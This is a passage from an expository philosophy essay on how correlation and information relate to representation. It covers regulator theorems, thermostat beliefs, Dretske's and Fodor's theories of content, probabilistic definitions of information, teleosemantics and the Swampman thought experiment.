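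Wentworth proves this in general under four conditions. The regulator makes optimal decisions, the information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator stores as little as it can. The fourth condition is that the later data can present enough different decisions that, for any two different posteriors, at least one decision requires different choices. The stored summary then corresponds one to one with the posterior.

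This is more than correlation, because the early data can affect the later choice only through the summary, and the choices link each note to a particular probability. The theorem doesn't specify the labels, so the notes might be the letters A, B and C. But a hiker who accepts the 30% bet after reading B and refuses it after reading A is treating rain as more likely after B than after A. The hiker's bets distinguish a plain copy from an inverted one, which mutual information can't do. If someone swapped the two letters in the hiker's notebook, the notes would carry as much information about the weather as before, but the hiker would lose money.

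However, the theorem doesn't say that a note's content is determined by how the regulator uses it. That claim is a theory of representation and needs its own defence. The theorem also covers only optimal regulators, whose summaries match the true posterior. If the climate changed so that rain followed the readings for note A 60% of the time, the hiker would still bet as if the chance were 20%. The hiker would no longer be optimal, so the theorem wouldn't apply to what we would naturally call a mistake. Finally, the summary is an estimate of the system's state. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to store a world model, which would predict how the environment changes and responds to actions.

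### Shared algorithmic information

Ruffini defines a model without using probabilities of states. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million zeros and almost always high for a million coin tosses. Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as programs that exchange signals, and defines the information they share as

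M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R).

M is the number of bits saved by describing the regulator and the world together instead of separately. The regulator contains a model of the world, in Ruffini's sense, if M exceeds zero by more than a small margin.

To measure success, Ruffini compares the world's output with the regulator on and off. The gap Δ is the complexity of the output with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. If shorter programs are more probable in advance, then after someone observes the output x with the regulator on, the probability of any particular pair of programs satisfies

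P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of the gap halves this limit. Ruffini infers that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information.

This inference goes too far, because the limit applies to each pair separately. Suppose the world is a machine that plays a recording of a million random bits and prints zeros while somebody holds down its mute button. A regulator that only holds down the button produces a gap of nearly a million bits, but M can't be much larger than K(R), the length of the regulator's program, which is tiny. The theorem makes each particular recording extremely improbable, but there are 2^1,000,000 possible recordings, so together they can still account for a substantial share of the probability once we know that the output is complex with the regulator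 off.

Ruffini grants in an appendix that a single run can't certify shared information. In one example there, the world prints only zeros if the regulator's first few signals are zeros, and a regulator could start that way for unrelated reasons. Ruffini advises looking for a large gap that persists across tasks, which is better evidence because holding down one button would fail at most other tasks. But even a persistent gap is evidence of M, which is symmetric, like mutual information, and barely changes if one inverts all of a regulator's signals.

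Ruffini's definition covers ordinary thermostats, which the internal model principle leaves out. A simple on/off thermostat lets the temperature vary between two limits, so it doesn't need the internal model that perfect regulation would require. Ruffini still credits it with a very compressed model of the room.

### A thermostat's as-if beliefs

Virgo and colleagues also cover such thermostats, with a definition that refers to beliefs. Suppose a room can be at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and each step it warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on when it reads 19 and off when it reads 21, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. An observer can interpret the state "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

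Such an interpretation has to be consistent. Write ψ(x) for the set of temperatures that the thermostat supposedly believes possible in state x. Work out what the heater would do to each of them, and discard any result that conflicts with the next reading, s. If x′ is the thermostat's next state, the condition is

update(ψ(x), heater setting, s) ⊆ ψ(x′),

so every temperature that is still possible must be in the new belief. Four cases need checking.

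| Thermostat | Room | Next temperature | Next state | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | On | 19 or 20 |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 | 19 | On | 19 or 20 |

The next temperature is always in the new belief, so the interpretation is consistent. Other readings can't occur if the old belief was true, and the condition doesn't apply to them. A perfect reasoner would know the exact temperature after each reading. The thermostat can't store that much with only two states, but the condition requires only that its new belief include the true temperature.

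The consistency condition rules out some interpretations. Suppose an observer swapped the beliefs, so that "on" meant 20 or 21 and "off" meant 19 or 20. When the heater warms the room from 20 to 21, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief that the room is at 19 or 20 is false. The swap leaves the mutual information at 0.5 bits, but it violates the consistency condition, provided the observer has already decided which environment the beliefs are about.

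The general proof uses the same construction. The four cases in the table form a cycle that the thermostat and the room never leave. Virgo and colleagues count a regulator as good if there is some set of joint states, all acceptable, that the regulator and its environment never leave once they are in it. Each regulator state can then stand for the environment states that occur with it in that set. They prove that this interpretation is always consistent and that, under it, the regulator always believes its goal is met. The goal can also concern the regulator itself, so an animal that keeps its temperature steady can be interpreted as having beliefs about its surroundings.

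In this construction, each belief only lists the environment states that can accompany a regulator state, which is a correlation without the probabilities. As with the free energy principle's mapping, the beliefs are true whenever the system behaves as usual.

A doorstop, for example, has one state and no sensors, and it succeeds by staying where it is. The theorem attributes to it the belief that the door is in one of the situations in which the door stays open. This belief is consistent and never has to change, because each of those situations leads only to others in which the door stays open. If the draughts in the house are complicated, the belief might be too, but all of that complexity is in the house, with which the doorstop shares 0 bits of information.

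Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who solves the case by updating their beliefs with every clue. Most regulators fall between the two, and Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure where a given regulator falls. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

### Real patterns and the observer's choices

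Virgo and colleagues take their approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer predicts what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. The observer has to choose where the agent ends, what its goal is and how it pursues that goal. Usually several interpretations are consistent, and Virgo and colleagues think nothing about the system itself makes one of them correct. If the thermostat senses temperature through a metal strip that bends to one of three positions, an observer could equally interpret the thermostat's states as beliefs about the strip.

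The observer can also attribute false beliefs. According to *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), the model an observer attributes to a system is part of the interpretation and need not match the true environment. Suppose somebody connects the thermostat to an air conditioner, so that "on" now cools the room. An observer who keeps the old interpretation will conclude that the thermostat is often wrong about the temperature. Another observer can always find an interpretation on which the thermostat is right, even if that interpretation attributes only the belief that the room has some temperature. Whether these as-if beliefs are false therefore depends on the observer's interpretation.

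Dennett argued in 1991 that the patterns that make such interpretations work are real, and Virgo and colleagues agree, so the beliefs need not exist only in the observer's mind. The swapped interpretation of the thermostat fails whatever the observer prefers. Roughly, Dennett counted a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. Attributing beliefs to the thermostat shortens the description very little, because "on at 19, off at 21" is already as short as any description of what it believes. Attributing beliefs to the detective helps much more, since nobody could predict the detective's next visit by listing the states of their neurons. But even a real pattern can leave open what the beliefs are about, because the thermostat's switching fits both beliefs about the room and beliefs about the strip.

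Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, draw a related distinction between being a model and having one. They say the governor of a steam engine is a model of its environment for an outside observer, but doesn't have one. A brain, they think, has a model if it carries out inference with a generative model of its sensory input. Having a model, they suggest, may help explain imagination and thinking about what might have happened. They see the distinction as one of degree.

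The theorems don't fit neatly on either side of the distinction between being a model and having one. Virgo and colleagues say their theorem is about having a model, because the regulator's states encode beliefs. But they grant that it could also be about being a model, because the observer supplies the interpretation. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a controller that is a model in the internal model principle's sense also has one in a restricted sense. Its states can be interpreted as beliefs that keep up with the environment, but observations never change those beliefs, much as a passenger could work out where a train is from the timetable without looking out of the window.

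A more useful test, from Seth and colleagues, is whether the hypothesis that a system has a model leads to new, checkable predictions. If the thermostat had a model of the room that it could run by itself, it should keep switching at roughly the right times for a while after its sensor stuck at 20. In fact, it would stay on or off indefinitely. By contrast, a person crossing a familiar room when the lights go out can usually still avoid the table.

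## Natural information and the problem of error

An observer can interpret a thermostat's states as beliefs about a room, but smoke indicated fire before there were any observers. If we could build the content of representations from relations like this, that content wouldn't depend on anyone's interpretation. This is the most direct route from correlation to representation. Its main obstacle is explaining how a representation can be wrong, since smoke doesn't indicate fire when there is no fire.

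In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished natural from nonnatural meaning. If a patient's spots mean measles, in the natural sense, then the patient has measles, and it would be contradictory to add that he hasn't. Three rings on a bus's bell mean, in the nonnatural sense, that the bus is full, but one can add without contradiction that it isn't, because the conductor has made a mistake. Beliefs are like the rings, since they can be false. But Grice explained nonnatural meaning by what somebody intends an audience to believe, and an intention already has content, so anyone looking for the source of content has to start with something like natural meaning.

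### Why Dretske required certainty

The philosopher Fred Dretske took this approach in a book of 1981, which he summarised in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). Let r be a signal and k be what the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that some thing s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

For Dretske, a signal carries the information that s is F only if the signal makes it certain that s is F, and this was not certain already. A fuel gauge carries the information that the tank contains petrol only if its reading rules out an empty tank. The certainty must also rest on a lawful regularity, though Dretske later required only that the regularity not be accidental. If two rooms both happen to be at 22°C, the thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because it would have read 22°C whatever the temperature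 there.

Unlike mutual information, which is an average, Dretske's definition applies to single signals and gives each one a content that a sentence can express. Information in this sense can also run in only one direction. A fingerprint on a gun can make it certain that a particular person held the gun, but holding the gun doesn't make a fingerprint certain, since the person might have worn gloves.

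Certainty is such a strict requirement that the noisy copy from the first section never carries the information that the original bit was 1. Dretske had several reasons for requiring it. For example, suppose a probability of 90% were enough. A glimpse of an animal might make it 91% likely to be a horse and 91% likely to be brown but, if these are independent, only 83% likely to be a brown horse. The glimpse would then carry the information that the animal is a horse and that it is brown, but not that it is a brown horse.

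Information would also be lost in transmission. Dretske accepts the xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Under a 90% standard, the heater, air and thermometer from the first section would violate this principle. Each link would meet the standard, but the thermometer matches the heater only 82% of the time, so it would carry no information about whether the heater is on.

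Finally, Dretske wanted information to be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones can't know, without looking, that it is red, so a probability of 0.94 isn't enough. Any other threshold below 1 would face the same objection and would also be arbitrary.

These arguments are weaker than they seem when applied to representation. In *Probability and Information*, Patrick Suppes replied that we do become more doubtful of a conclusion as it depends on more kinds of evidence, and that in the real world we should expect information to decay along a chain. The argument from knowledge is harder to dismiss, but an animal that runs when there is a 94% chance of a predator acts sensibly whether or not it knows that a predator is there.

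The requirement also means that very few signals carry any information. Dretske answers that people take some conditions for granted in every measurement. A voltmeter's spring might go slack, but engineers ignore this when they work out how much information the meter's reading carries, much as people call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, doubts that this is enough. A ringing doorbell would carry the information that there is a visitor only if nobody else could be ringing it, and children who ring and run away are too common to ignore.

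A more serious problem is that information can't be false, because a signal carries the information that s is F only if s is F. Dretske accepts this, and says that misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But a belief can be false, so its content can't simply be the information it carries.

### Horses and cows at night

Suppose that a state in somebody's brain fires for 99% of the horses they see and for 5% of the cows they see at night, that they see the two equally often, and that nothing else sets the state off. We would like to say that the state represents horses and is mistaken when it fires at a cow. The probability of a horse, given that the state has fired, is

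0.99 / (0.99 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

This is below 1, so the firing doesn't carry the information that there is a horse. It carries only the information that there is a horse or a cow at night. If the state represents this, it is right every time it fires, including when it fires at cows.

Further mistakes would only add to the list of things the state represents. If a moose in fog also set the state off, the state would represent a horse, a cow at night or a moose in fog, and it would still never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew attention to this difficulty in 1984, and it became known as the disjunction problem. It also arises for the simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* observes that on such a theory, a would-be error no longer counts as an error once it occurs.

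A theory of content has to exclude some causes that involve no mistake, as well as the cow. The question "What do jockeys ride?" makes people think of horses, although nobody mistakes the question for a horse. And whenever a horse sets off the state through the eyes, a pattern of light on the retina does so too.

### Training and ideal conditions

Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a period of learning. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water in a certain place, even if the mapmaker got it wrong, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. He thought teaching could give a state in a child's brain a similar role. An adult shows the child birds and other things, correcting the child's mistakes, until some state responds consistently to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state still means that there is a bird, so the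 child has a false belief.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also had a deeper objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, about what would have happened during the lessons. Suppose a child learns about horses by day. If the teacher had shown the child a cow at night just before the last lesson ended, the child's state would have had the same 5% chance of firing as it has a day later. So we could equally well say that the child learned to recognise either horses or cows seen at night, and that no cow happened to turn up at night during the lessons. The teacher's intention to teach the child about horses could settle which description is right, but then the child's state would get its content from that intention, which needs explaining too.

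Dretske discusses a similar worry about water. Every sample of water a child sees contains oxygen, so why doesn't the child acquire the concept of oxygen? Dretske answers that the child isn't responding to the oxygen, as we can check by showing the child rust, which also contains oxygen. This is a good answer, but the same kind of check raises a problem for the horse example, because if we show the child enough cows at night, the state will fire at some of them.

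Perhaps the corrections matter more than what the teacher had in mind. A child who tries to saddle a cow will learn something even without a teacher. But content then depends on what the corrections were selecting for, an idea Dretske later developed into a theory of functions that states acquire through learning.

Under another kind of theory, such as the one Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977, a state represents whatever sets it off in good conditions. For example, a tree's rings give its age as long as the weather has been normal. Likewise, if only horses set a state off in daylight and at close range, it represents horses, and it is in error when a cow sets it off in the dark.

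Fodor raised two objections to this. First, in good conditions only horses in daylight set the state off, so the state might represent horses in daylight instead of horses. Even if it represents horses by day, the proposal allows it to represent horses or cows by night. Second, it is unclear which conditions are good. Daylight is good for recognising horses but not stars, so it seems we need to know what a state represents before we can pick the conditions that determine what it represents. A defender could say that good conditions are those in which the perceptual system works as it should. This might well succeed, but only by appealing to the system's function.

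Isaac (2018) suggests that error arises instead when ergodicity fails, which is roughly the assumption that every long run of signals has the same statistics. This might account for the errors of somebody who learned about horses by day and now works at night, but one would still have to explain why the daytime statistics determine the content.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, doesn't single out any period or conditions. It starts from the thought that cows at night set the state off only because horses do. The state represents horses if

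1. it is a law that horses cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, while horses don't depend on the other causes in the same way;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, whatever the order in which the causes were acquired.

We can apply the second condition by imagining each connection broken in turn. If horses no longer set the state off, cows at night wouldn't either, because they do so only when the person mistakes them for horses. But if the person bought a better torch and stopped confusing the two, horses would still set the state off. The same reasoning excludes the question about jockeys. The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs. They salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, so without this condition their salivation would mean food.

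This ingenious answer handles the cow better than any earlier proposal, but it has more trouble with appearances. Suppose horses trigger the state by having a certain look. If all horses changed their look, they would no longer trigger the state, but anything with the old look still would. If the old look stopped triggering the state, horses would stop triggering it too. Horses therefore trigger the state only because the look does, and not the reverse. By Fodor's conditions, the state then represents the look, so it is not in error when a cow in the dark has that look and triggers it.

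Horses have many looks, as well as a smell and a whinny. The argument that the state represents any single look therefore fails, because the state would still occur without that look. But each look would also still trigger the state if horses changed, so there may be no connection on which all the others depend. In that case the theory assigns the state no content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other cases in which the dependence fails. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called jade. At that time, neither could set off a state unless the other could too, so the dependence ran both ways. An electrode in the right place could set off the horse state directly, and would do so even if horses no longer did. Fodor can exclude the electrode by restricting the theory to "intact" perceivers. But "intact" presumably means that the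 perceptual system is working properly, so this reply seems to need a notion of function.

The most troubling objection is that the theory may presuppose what it is supposed to explain. According to the theory, cows can cause the state only because horses can. But the state is an event in some neurons, which many things might cause, and the obvious explanation for the dependence is that the state means "horse" and people mistake cows for horses. A defender can reply that the theory requires only that the dependence hold, whatever the reason. That is logically fair, but until somebody explains the dependence without appealing to meaning, we have little reason to think it exists wherever there is content.

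### Weaker probabilistic definitions

Most of these proposals aim to find a privileged set of causes. One could instead give up Dretske's demand for certainty. On Scarantino's definition, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state of affairs, relative to some background data. The size of the change is

log₂ [P(after the signal) / P(before the signal)].

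When the horse state fires, the probability of a horse rises from 50% to 95%, a change of 0.93 bits. The probability of a cow at night falls from 50% to 5%, a change of −3.32 bits. The signal's full content consists of these changes and the new probabilities.

The information an observation carries depends on the background data, as an example from the statistician I. J. Good shows. One possible world has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. If the worlds are equally likely and a bird picked at random turns out to be a black crow, the probability that all crows are black falls from 50% to about 9%. Scarantino accepts that information therefore depends on a possible receiver's background data, but holds that it is still objective once those data are fixed.

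This definition fits alarm calls, frowns and tracks in the snow, but it doesn't allow for error. If the animal turns out to be a cow, a horse was still 95% likely given the firing. Scarantino agrees that natural information can't be false, and offers the definition as a starting point for theories of representation.

Other philosophers have tried to explain error by comparing probabilities. Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) proposes that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* (Artiga and Sebastián, 2020) states the proposal as two conditions. A state R represents S if S is more likely than anything else to cause R, and if S is more likely given R than given any other representation. The second condition distinguishes a state for horses from a state for mammals,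 even though horses cause both.

In the example, horses set the state off 99% of the time and cows at night 5% of the time. The combined class of horses and cows at night sets it off only 52% of the time, so horses have the higher rate. Responding to a cow is then an error, and we didn't need to appeal to a teacher, ideal conditions or a function to show this. But a narrower class can have an even higher rate. If the state fires at every horse seen by day and misses a few at dusk, then horses seen by day are more likely to set it off than horses in general. Robert Rupert's version of the theory avoids this by considering only natural kinds, which include horses but not horses seen by day. However, it doesn't explain how anyone represents chairs, since they aren't a natural kind.

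Artiga and Sebastián's counterexample to Usher's theory involves natural kinds. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, so predators avoid it. Suppose that a state in a predator's brain fires for 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies, and that droneflies make up 60% of the two groups combined. Most firings are then responses to droneflies, but the state seems to represent bees, or at least something dangerous, because otherwise we couldn't explain why the predator leaves harmless food alone. On Usher's theory the state can't represent bees, since bees are no more likely than droneflies to set it off. If bees evolved to look a little less like they do now, droneflies would set it off more reliably than bees, and the theory would imply that it represents droneflies rather than bees.

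Artiga and Sebastián object that such theories let content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal represents. In this example, however, the tie is enough to cause the failure, no matter how many bees there are. The difficulty arises because a good mimic affects the predator's senses in the same way as a bee. Rupert could accept that the state represents droneflies, but that would not explain the predator's caution. One could also say that it represents things that look like bees. That is plausible for a simple predator, but people can mistake droneflies for bees while thinking about bees, not just about things that look like them.

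### What information explains

Natural information is much better at explaining why a state is worth relying on. Suppose a thief enters a dark field to steal a horse and approaches an animal only when the horse state fires. The state fires at the same rates as before, but the proportion of horses varies.

| Horses among the animals | Chance of a horse when the state fires | Change in probability |
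|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.93 bits |
| 10% | 69% | 2.78 bits |
| 1% | 17% | 4.06 bits |

In the last field, cows trigger most of the firings, but relying on the state still leads the thief to a horse in one approach out of six instead of one in a hundred. By Dretske's definition, the state carries no information about horses in any of the three fields. Scarantino's definition explains why the state is a useful guide in all three, including the last, where it is wrong most often but helps the thief most.

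Information can also explain why many different causes have the same effect. A driver sees the fuel gauge from different angles and in different light, and the resulting patterns on the retina may have no physical property in common. But each carries the information that the tank is nearly empty, which is why each leads the driver to a petrol station. Dretske counts information as a cause only when the effect depends on the property of the signal that carries it. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, the information has caused your belief. The same knocks may frighten a fly, but the information doesn't cause the fright, because any knocking that loud would have the same effect.

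None of this requires the state to be right or wrong about anything. When the thief leads a cow out of the field, the probabilities fit both a horse detector that has made a mistake and a detector of horses and cows that has worked correctly. The mistake seems obvious because the thief was relying on the state to find a horse.

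## Biological function as the source of content

Biological function seems to offer a standard for mistakes that doesn't depend on anybody's wants. A heart is supposed to pump blood whether or not anyone intends it to, and perhaps a brain state is supposed, in the same sense, to occur when a horse is near. Philosophers call theories that base content on such functions teleosemantics. Wants can also set a standard, as when a thief who wants a horse mistakenly takes a cow, but wants have content that needs explaining too, and most animals have no such plans.

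### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise at every beat. The two effects correlate perfectly, but only pumping is the heart's function. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, which is why animals have hearts today. The noise was a by-product that did not contribute to this success. It has been useful since the invention of the stethoscope, but that is much too recent to explain why anyone has a heart. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends the general view that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

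This gives "supposed to" a meaning without requiring a designer. A diseased heart that can't pump exists because earlier hearts pumped, so pumping is still its function, even though it fails at it. Millikan (1989) argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that accounts based on what a thing can do at present don't explain this, because the diseased heart can't pump. Comparing it with typical hearts doesn't help either, since some things typically fail at their function. Attracting a mate is the function of a mating display, for example, even if most displays fail. On a rival account by Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to a larger system, so clouds arguably have the function of making rain in the water cycle. Millikan agrees that clouds make rain but says that they have no purpose, and nobody thinks a cloud is defective if it doesn't rain.

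Functions of this kind don't give anyone a reason to act. As Papineau (2022) notes in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, our knuckles may have evolved for hitting, but that doesn't mean we ought to hit people. A trait can also lose its function. The forelimbs of penguins' ancestors evolved for flight, but a penguin's flippers aren't broken wings, so some philosophers hold that only fairly recent selection determines a trait's function.

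### How an alarm can be false

One of Millikan's examples is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail when it notices danger. Nearby beavers then dive. Suppose that a beaver slaps at a falling branch. The function of diving makes this a false alarm:

1. Beavers dive at a slap because diving saved earlier beavers from danger, so escaping danger is the function of the dive.
2. The dive can perform this function only if there is danger nearby.
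3. The slap therefore represents that there is danger nearby, since this is the condition under which the response to it works.
4. The slap at the branch is of the same type as the slaps that saved those beavers, so it has the same content, which in this case is false.

The branch doesn't become part of what the signal represents, because branches never helped to explain why beavers dive. The simple causal theory, by contrast, does make the cow at night part of what is represented.

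A signal can even be wrong most of the time. Suppose that a beaver uses 1 unit of energy to dive, that it loses the equivalent of 100 units if it stays put when there is a predator, and that a predator is present at only 5% of slaps. A beaver that ignores a slap then loses 5 units on average and one that dives loses 1, so selection favours diving, although 95% of the slaps are false alarms. Under the free energy principle's mapping, the slap would instead stand for safety, the condition most likely to accompany it.

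### Consumers, producers and learning

The third step above looks at what the slap does for the beavers that respond to it. This is Millikan's approach, which distinguishes a state's producer, the mechanism that makes it, from its consumer, the mechanism that acts on it. Both can be parts of one brain. A state's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the way that explains why such consumers exist. The condition must also vary with the state according to a rule, so the slap doesn't mean that there is gravity, although beavers need gravity too. New states can have content because they get their functions from the mechanisms that make them. For example, an octopus's skin may form a pattern that no octopus has ever had, but the pattern's function is still to hide the octopus because the mechanism that made it evolved for camouflage.

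Papineau's account, published in 1984, the same year as Millikan's, starts from desires. A desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. A belief's content is whatever has to be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. Suppose a desire for food and a belief together make someone go to the fridge. Going there will satisfy the desire only if there is food in the fridge, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

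The account works less well for unusual desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so selection can't have favoured the desire for its effects. Papineau could reply that the desire is built from concepts that got their content in older desires. But he would then have to explain why content belongs first to whole desires in some cases and to their parts in others.

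Neander instead bases content on the function of the system that produces a representation. According to *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a perceptual state represents C if the system that produces the state has the function of responding to C by doing so. Light from a red berry also triggers the state for red, so Neander adds a condition that excludes the light because selection favoured responding to it as a means of responding to the berry's colour, and not the other way round.

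According to Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Dretske's 1988 account holds that a state comes to represent something when learning recruits it to cause a movement because of what it indicates. For example, a state in a rat's brain occurs only when a light is on, and pressing a lever brings food only then. As the rat learns this, the state comes to cause lever-pressing because it indicates the light. The state then has the function of indicating the light, and it is in error if something else later triggers it in the dark.

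Dretske still requires certainty for indication, so the state can't be wrong while the rat is learning, which is hard to believe of any real brain. The other three accounts require only that a state coincided with its content often enough to be useful.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrates a deeper difference with imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Suppose somebody plants a red flag among the snorf, and a kimu eagerly runs towards it.

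| Account | The kimu's state represents | At the flag, the state is |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | A place with fewer snorf | False |
| Papineau | A place where a desire to avoid snorf would be satisfied | False |
| Neander | Something red | True |
| Dretske | Something red | True |

On Dretske's account, the state probably represents red, because it makes it certain that something is red but only likely that there are no snorf. Dretske would add that this content can't explain the climbing, because the kimu didn't learn to climb.

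Pietroski thinks it absurd to say that the state is about snorf, since a kimu might not recognise one standing in front of it. Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf, and replies that if states could represent only the properties that trigger them, a tortoise couldn't represent its food as food, because nobody can see that something is nutritious. Each side has a point, since red explains where the kimu go and the absence of snorf explains why going there has kept them alive.

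### Testing the four accounts

Functions explain why a signal represents its object and not the reverse. The past correlation between tail slaps and danger explains why beavers respond to slaps, but it doesn't explain why danger occurs. Functions also allow for error, although Dretske's version allows error only after learning has ended.

It is less clear that biological functions give a state one particular content. Philosophers who agree on every detail of the kimu's history still disagree about what the kimu's state represents. Even on Millikan's account alone, the content may be too specific. Diving saved earlier beavers only when there was nothing dangerous under the water, so perhaps a beaver's tail slap represents danger above the surface and none below it. Similar doubts arise about other organisms, including frogs and some bacteria that carry magnets.

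Philosophers also dispute whether functions make content explanatory. Papineau (2022) argues that truth conditions reveal a pattern that a list of causes leaves out. The sound of the slap explains why the beavers dive, while its truth explains why diving gets them out of danger. But this pattern depends only on what diving achieves now, and Papineau grants that theories that define functions by present benefits explain it equally well.

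Ludwig raises a sharper problem for Dretske. The state in the rat acquires the function of indicating the light only once it causes the rat to press the lever, so the function can't explain why the state causes the pressing. The state does so because it indicated the light during training. Ludwig is right about this, but the objection only partly undermines Dretske's account. Saying that the state represents the light is still a short way of citing the history that explains the rat's habit, even though Ludwig would prefer to cite that history directly.

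Human beliefs are harder for Dretske to accommodate because they have no fixed effects. Someone who believes you have insulted them may insult you back, plan revenge or do nothing. As Ludwig points out, this makes it difficult to identify the movement that learning recruited the belief to cause.

### Optimization and direction

Processes other than natural selection can also shape one thing to fit another. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski drops the emphasis on biology and proposes that a thing means what it has been optimized to reflect. This covers both a map that a cartographer keeps correcting and a neural network that engineers train.

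Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two correlated things represents the other. Demski argues that optimization does. When a map doesn't match a coastline, the cartographer redraws the map to fit the coastline, so the map is about the coastline.

This works for maps and beliefs but gets the direction of representation wrong for plans. A gardener who clips a hedge to match a drawing optimizes the hedge to fit the drawing, yet the drawing represents the hedge. Papineau's account handles plans better, because a desire or plan can have the function of bringing about what it represents.

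Optimization also doesn't settle which code is in use. If a process rewarded only mutual information, an inverted copy would do as well as a plain one. Demski therefore measures fit relative to an intended code, but then something has to determine that code. For the beavers, the dive determines it, because diving is the right response to danger and a waste of effort otherwise.

Lies are a hard case for Demski's proposal. Somebody who says "the sun is green today" to deceive hasn't chosen the words to fit the sun, but the sentence still means that the sun is green today. Demski answers that a community works to keep words meaningful by discouraging lying and correcting people who say "wire" when they mean a hose. Such a speaker does mean a hose, in one sense, but the word "wire" doesn't, because the community's efforts outweigh the speaker's. A lie likewise gets its meaning from the community's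 efforts, which the liar exploits.

This is a good answer for words, and Millikan could say something similar, since words get their functions from being copies of earlier words. Demski also considers the idea that a lie means whatever the speaker is trying to make the listener think. But the meaning of the listener's thought would then have to be explained the same way, perhaps as a message to the listener's future self, and so on without end.

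Thoughts can be dishonest too, and the answer about communities doesn't cover them. Suppose a patient comes to believe in a full recovery because the belief is comforting. Nobody corrects the patient's private concepts, and nothing has optimized this belief to fit the facts. The belief can still be false if its concepts, such as health, got their content from other thoughts that evidence did shape. The proposal therefore has to apply to the parts that thoughts share, because it would give this thought the wrong meaning if applied to it alone.

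### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles in a swamp coming together by chance to form an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd. But he has no ancestors, and neither selection nor learning has shaped him. On a theory that bases functions on history, his heart pumps blood but does not have the function of pumping it. If content depends on such functions, he has no beliefs.

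Everyone agrees that Swampman lacks some of Davidson's thoughts. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, for example, because he wasn't there. It is much harder to accept that he has no thoughts about the water around him. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has experiences, such as seeing red. It would then presumably seem to him that something is red, which looks like a representation.

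Millikan accepts the consequence and says that such a replica "falls under no norms". People would mistakenly think it had purposes, as they mistake fool's gold for gold. In practice, anything with such intricate working parts has a history of selection, just as anything that turns litmus paper red is an acid, but the parts don't give it purposes any more than turning the paper red makes something an acid. Dretske made a similar point by imagining a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a replica of his car. The replica's fuel gauge doesn't move, but it isn't broken, because nobody designed it to show anything.

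Papineau once replied that a good theory can overrule our intuitions about Swampman. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat, given that they had no plans or projects. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau (2001) agrees that killing them would clearly be wrong and offers a different reply.

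The new reply distinguishes the role that beliefs play in guiding action from the states that play it. In the actual world, states with a history of selection play this role, much as H₂O plays the role of water. If a different liquid were clear, tasteless and good to drink on some imaginary planet, that wouldn't refute the chemistry of water. Likewise, an imaginary Swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics, though Papineau concedes that plenty of actual Swamppeople would. One can even say that the imaginary Swampman has beliefs, if "belief" applies to whatever plays the role in the situation under discussion.

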